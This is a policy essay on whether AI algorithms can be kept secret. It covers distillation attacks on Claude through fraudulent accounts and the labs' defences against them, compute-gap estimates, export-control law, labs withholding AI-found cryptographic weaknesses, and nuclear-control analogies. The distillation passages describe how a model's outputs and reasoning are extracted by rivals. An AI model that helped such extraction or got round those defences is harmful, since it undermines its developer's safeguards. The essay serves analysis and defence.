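A rival that distills a model gets some of the results of a secret method without learning the method. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is also a legitimate technique that labs use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune's coverage of the accusation (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

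Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens of text this way. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens from R1 to train its versions of Qwen2.5.

The practice has continued. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. It also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had neither blacklisted a Chinese company for distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it.

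The labs have therefore had to defend themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. One method stops users from editing conversation history, which distillers had done to extract Claude's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a similar mix of model training, detection and enforcement.

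Where the true figure lies in Anthropic's range matters a lot. A 90 percent cut would reduce MiniMax's 100 billion tokens to 10 billion, still more than DeepSeek used, but a 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, which might be too little.

The best outside evidence that the defenses work is still the delay to GLM-5.5 from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which Anthropic has accused of distilling American models' hacking abilities. But only one anonymous source told The Business Times that the defenses were partly to blame. GLM-5.5 could have been late anyway because of its size. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI released instead.

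### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether a lab that far behind could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying them or distilling other labs' models. A method helps such a lab catch up only if it helps the lab more than it helps the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the gap stays the same.

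Epoch AI concludes that invention, if anything, favors the labs with more compute. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and the larger ones can run more of them and pay researchers more. Large Transformer-based language models, the laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Smaller labs still have a reason to invent, because they have to economize, and they lose less when a risky idea fails because their training runs are smaller.

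Copying a method takes fewer resources than developing it, but it still takes time. Even a lab that understood a competitor's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the competitor kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying has saved them little research.

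Distillation helps the smaller labs most, since the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek trained the Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, and the models then reached scores on a graduate-level science test that would otherwise have taken several times as much initial training compute. Their scores on a mathematics test would have taken a hundred times as much or more. Narrow tests like these exaggerate the benefit, so Epoch AI also looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one of the techniques its makers used. People comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

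Distillation has limits too. R1 scored 71.5 percent on the science test, while Qwen models trained on its outputs scored 62 percent with 32 billion parameters and 34 percent with 1.5 billion. A lab can also keep its strongest model private or sell it only to selected customers. Building a model that reasons well across many kinds of task usually requires training by trial and error, and a rival has to build its own systems for that.

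Epoch AI guesses that distillation effectively shrinks a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several, but doesn't close it. If distillation makes a lab three times as efficient, for example, a tenfold gap becomes about 3.3-fold. That would help explain why Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and its estimate combines savings in training text, model size and compute that are hard to compare. It did not expect the gap in compute itself to narrow much over the next two or three years, and it warned that the leaders could pull ahead by using their best models to speed up their research.

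### What a secret is worth

Since methods leak, what matters is how much a leader gains before they do. Suppose better methods multiply efficiency by *g* each year, and a rival gets each method *L* months after the leader. The leader's advantage in effective compute from secrecy alone is then:

**Advantage from secrecy = g^(L/12)**

*Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites an estimate by MIT and Epoch AI researchers that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every eight or nine months from 2012 to 2023. That makes *g* between 2.5 and 2.8. The data end before the first reasoning models, so 3 is a reasonable round number for today, but the true figure could be much higher.

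| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Advantage if secrets last 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Months of secrecy needed to equal a tenfold chip gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 12 |

If *g* is 3 and secrets last six months, secrecy is worth a factor of 1.7, far less than a tenfold lead in chips. Matching that lead would take about 25 months of secrecy, much longer than in any case in this section. The formula also overstates the value of secrecy, because it assumes that the rival discovers nothing independently.

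A government deciding where to put its effort needs to compare how much it can increase each advantage, rather than how large each one already is. Better security that kept secrets for twelve months instead of six would raise the leader's advantage from 1.7-fold to threefold. Chip controls would have to widen a tenfold gap to about seventeenfold for the same proportional gain. Which is easier depends on how good the labs' security and the enforcement of chip controls already are.

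The same numbers can be converted into time. If each side's stock of compute grows fourfold a year, in line with past growth in training compute, and *g* is 3, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A tenfold gap in chips then puts the rival about eleven months behind, and six months of secrecy adds less than three months.

### Breakthroughs and scale

Progress is less smooth than the formula assumes. Hampton notes that the same research attributed about a fifth of the progress since 2017 to the Transformer alone. If a lab finds one method that makes it ten times as efficient and keeps it secret for six months, the method gives it the same advantage during those months as a tenfold lead in chips. If the lab uses the time to train a model that speeds up its next round of research, some of the benefit will remain after rivals learn the method.

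Some methods also work better for whoever has more chips. Epoch AI says the Transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with training compute. In a hypothetical example, the leader has 10 units of compute, the rival has 1, and the leader finds a method that multiplies its efficiency by ten. One version of the method works equally well for the rival, and the other only doubles the rival's efficiency.

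| Kind of method | Leader's effective compute | Rival's before leak | Rival's after leak | Leader's advantage before leak | After leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works equally well at any scale | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Works best at large scale | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 50 |

The leader loses nine-tenths of its advantage to the leak in the first case and half in the second. So if the most important methods are like the Transformer, a government gains less by guarding them and more by restricting chips. Distillation is harder to fit into this comparison, because the rival learns from a strong model that the leader trained on its own chips.

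### What the law can reach

Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that courts will generally uphold agencies' decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. But before officials control an emerging technology, the act requires them to consider whether other countries are developing it, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would limit its spread.

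Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed few of them. When Cremean wrote, the existing controls applied only to a few specialized kinds of closed AI.

Export rules mostly don't cover published code and weights, and the government would risk losing in court if it tried to require a license to publish them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged rules that required a license to publish encryption source code. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules in the meantime. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left open whether national security could justify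 a restriction. It is also unclear whether model weights would get the same protection, since nobody can read them as a programmer reads code.

The government therefore has few ways to make a private lab keep its own discovery secret, and usually has to rely on the lab's cooperation.

### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 two labs cooperated after their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) had already described attacks on a new digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

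The later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They also said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods.

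The two companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Keeping a document secret would not have been enough, because a customer with a similar model might ask it to find the weaknesses again.

The secret had lasted for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the labs and the government began in the summer. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

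Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objects to slowing the research itself in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to fix their systems. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI labs, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them too. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in more cryptography research. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have their own reasons to avoid a pause, cite her argument in their statement.

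The companies' account supports her, since two labs found such weaknesses separately within a few months. But both have enormous amounts of compute, and a Chinese lab with a tenth as much might take considerably longer. The announcements may also have shortened rivals' search. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that a British official confirmed the discovery was new and valid, and that his agency said it concerned algorithms now in use. Rivals therefore know there is something to find and roughly where to look, as they did after OpenAI announced o1. But officials could hardly have persuaded everyone to replace their encryption without disclosing that it was flawed.

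This secret has to last only until people replace the vulnerable systems. After that, the weaknesses will be useful mainly for reading old recorded messages. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. That could take almost seven months from the joint statement, and many other organizations will surely take longer. If a rival finds the weaknesses as quickly as DeepSeek matched o1, some of the two companies' systems could still be vulnerable, along with a large part of the internet.

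## Where lessons from weapons controls fail for AI algorithms

Weapons history is an uncertain guide to AI algorithms because each of its usual lessons depended on a condition that may not hold for algorithms. The governments that guarded centrifuges and missiles hoped to hold rivals back for decades, but Anthropic and OpenAI may need to keep their cryptographic findings secret for only about seven months.

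| Usual lesson | Condition behind it |
|---|---|
| Stolen designs are not enough | The object is hard to make |
| Inexperience slows a copier | Skill passes mainly from person to person |
| Controls have time to work | Designs change slowly |
| It is worth a great deal to prevent a rival's first success | One crude weapon changes a state's position |
| Governments can lock up the knowledge | Governments own it |
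| Denial can hold a program up for years | The target has weak industry and few experts |

### From the method to the training run

Soviet engineers had accurate diagrams of American chips but could not make the chips reliably. A programmer who has the code for a better training method, however, can run it the same day, and the computer will carry out the steps exactly. Designs most often failed to help weapons programs because the recipients could not reliably make what the designs described, and that problem doesn't apply to an algorithm by itself.

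Developing a method often takes little equipment too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small.

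But a rival wants a good model, and training one is more like manufacturing. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and the team has to notice and fix whatever goes wrong. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips even with Huawei's engineers there to help. Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones, so developers need large tests, which are expensive. A rival can avoid some of that expense by copying only what the leader has already adopted. It still needs the chips and a practiced team, much as a country with bomb drawings still needed plutonium and engineers. If a method helps mainly at large scale, as the Transformer does, a rival with few chips gains less from copying it.

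### Can AI systems replace experienced researchers?

AI know-how was easier to pass on than bomb design even before AI systems could help. Much of a lab's experience ends up in its code and records of past experiments, which a newcomer can read and a thief can copy. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now supply some of the know-how that the code and records leave out.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams at the company used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers who once asked a colleague for help, as weapons factories asked Livermore's bomb designers, now seem to ask an AI agent.

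The amount of work AI agents do has grown quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November. It also reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

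These are the companies' own measurements, and more agent work doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

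AI agents do best when they can check their progress against a score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research problem on which nine agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems without such a score. The problems were the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

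The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with an OpenAI model went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

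Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and stronger models have come out since. But *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, suggests that research judgment is still a weakness. It measures how often a model agrees with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 percent of 92 pairs, narrowly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. None of the other leading models tested was clearly distinguishable from guessing. Humans agreed with the experts an estimated 77 percent of the time.

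A lab that copies needs less judgment about which research directions to pursue than a lab at the frontier. When OpenAI announced o1, its competitors learned which direction was worth pursuing, and much of what remained was engineering. AI agents may therefore help followers catch up well before agents can replace the leaders' best researchers. But the leaders have the best agents and can use them to pull ahead.

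AI systems can also help write down what experts know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and pass it to novices as concrete steps. If this works for chip engineers and AI researchers, companies will lose less know-how when employees leave, but more of it will be in a form that thieves can copy.

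China could use such help because Huawei's immature software has made its chips hard to train models on. Clark's *Import AI 482* describes AscendGYM, a benchmark that a Shenzhen research institute built to make it easier for AI to write kernels for Huawei's chips. Kernels are the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic, and few people can write fast ones.

Replacing people with agents takes a lot of compute. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of compute a day on agents, at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. Scher argues that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at the research. A rival would then suffer less from a shortage of experienced people and more from a shortage of chips.

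Stolen weights would also be more useful if the model could do research. Aschenbrenner thought a thief who took GPT-4 would soon have an obsolete model. Spies could not copy a team of bomb designers, but a thief who took a model that could do research might use it to develop the next one, and could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

### Secrets that age in months

Kemp pointed out that the centrifuge a country needs for its first bomb has hardly changed in half a century, so governments had time to find and close gaps in their export lists. A list of AI methods that took a year to negotiate would be partly out of date by the time it was published. Goswami notes that under the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule any member can block an update, and Russia is a member.

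Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but that controls on AI would erode constantly because rival states can match the best models within months. Their comparison understates how much the nuclear regime changed. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program, for example, states agreed to additional inspection arrangements. But the inspectors were still looking for uranium and plutonium, whereas officials trying to control AI methods would have to keep learning what to look for.

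The rapid aging of AI methods also limits the damage from a leak. A stolen training recipe is useful for perhaps a year, while a stolen centrifuge drawing can be useful for decades. The leader has to keep a method secret only until it has a better one. Some methods last much longer, such as the Transformer, which is still in general use nine years after Google published it. Bucy's task force distinguished between evolutionary and revolutionary advances, and that distinction fits AI quite well. Small improvements may not be worth guarding for long, but an advance as important as the Transformer would be.

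### A lead without a finish line

A state with one crude nuclear weapon is in a very different position from a state with none. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is more like engines or electricity, whose value depends on how well they work. A language model from 2023 gives a country very little influence today.

Successful denial means something different for AI than for nuclear weapons. A government trying to stop a rival's first bomb can lose most of what it was protecting when the rival tests one. With AI, each month of delay has some value, and no single leak is likely to settle the contest. But the leading country's job is never finished, so it has to keep the controls in place and accept continued lost sales and strained alliances.

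Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The leading companies take a similar possibility seriously, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the expectation that an early lead could compound once models help build their successors. If that is right, a few months could matter as much as a few years did in the nuclear race.

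A model capable enough to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers remains dangerous after better models appear. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions would give hospitals only that long to prepare. They favor stronger defenses instead, such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids.

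### Secrets that belong to companies

American law classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default, a doctrine known as "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. To keep most AI methods secret, the government depends on companies' cooperation. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure even for a company that wants to.

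AI algorithms differ most from the bomb. In the other Cold War cases, private companies owned much of the know-how, and IBM gave away manuals because customers needed them. Bucy's task force found that American jet engine makers guarded their methods well for commercial reasons. Leading AI companies now keep most of their best methods to themselves for similar reasons.

An AI company takes a bigger risk than an engine maker when it sells its product, because competitors can distill a model by training their own on its outputs, whereas they learn little by taking an engine apart.

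### A rival with its own researchers

Goswami names strong domestic research as one of the main factors that let a country overcome denial, and China has more of it than almost any earlier target. Chinese labs publish methods that American labs study, while Libya had trouble even organizing a research program and Pakistan's engineers struggled with the drawings that Khan stole.

The Soviet Union is a closer precedent. It had excellent physicists, and spying probably saved them only about two years on the bomb. Its computer industry lagged for much longer, mainly because of problems with its factories and incentives. A country with good researchers can still be slow to produce what they design, but the leading country has little reason to expect much from hiding ideas that those researchers could find themselves.

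Some advocates of AI non-proliferation accept this. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that this part of his plan was not meant to restrict other superpowers, because "that seems harder".

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI. The search covered two academic databases, a preprint server, the web and the reference lists of works already found. The works concern the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

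Hatz found that writers compare AI to nuclear weapons in three ways that do not require the two to be closely alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures, and use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once considered giving an international body control of a dangerous technology. It is also useful to discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Critics who list the differences between the two technologies therefore overlook much of the comparison's purpose.

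The reply is fair, but it supports studying nuclear history more than copying nuclear policy. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, which probably excluded many critics of the analogy. The works that discuss secrecy give little reason for optimism about guarding algorithms. Toby Ord, for example, concluded that even with security like that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

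Horowitz and Kahn object to the policy itself. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. In their view AI has no such input, because chips get past export controls, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. They add that AI is useful almost everywhere, so far more people want it than ever wanted nuclear technology. They would look instead to bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

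Defenders answer that the regime could restrict chips and not ideas. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) agrees that nuclear technology and AI both need finite physical inputs, but sees few other important similarities, partly because AI lacks the sharp division between civil and military programs that helped nuclear inspectors. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by historians at the Käte Hamburger Kolleg, argues that the nuclear division was never so clear. Most proliferation crises were about where the line lay, and states settled that by negotiation.

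Horowitz and Kahn are right that anyone can copy algorithms, but they go too far in denying that AI has any input that can be withheld from rivals. China still has far less AI compute than the United States, despite large-scale smuggling. Anyone can also copy much nuclear knowledge, which is why the nuclear regime concentrated on materials.

How much controls limited the spread of nuclear weapons is open to dispute. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop that controls which "started off really weak" had improved, and that only nine states have the bomb after eighty years. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. States kept adding to their nuclear capabilities but stopped short of building weapons. If much of the success came from states choosing not to build a bomb, chip controls alone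 are unlikely to repeat it, because AI makes money and few governments want to go without it.

A treaty between the United States and China would be different because each country would limit its own research as well as the other's. Robert Trager knows of no case in which major powers gave up developing a technology they considered vital to their security and could not replace. Scher, whose institute wants to halt work on superintelligence, has listed 28 ways to support such a treaty, including rewards for whistleblowers and automated review of labs' code. Scher informally guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of the previous level. The hardest part of enforcement would be finding secret data centers, where AI systems might continue the research without the human experts whom inspectors know to watch.
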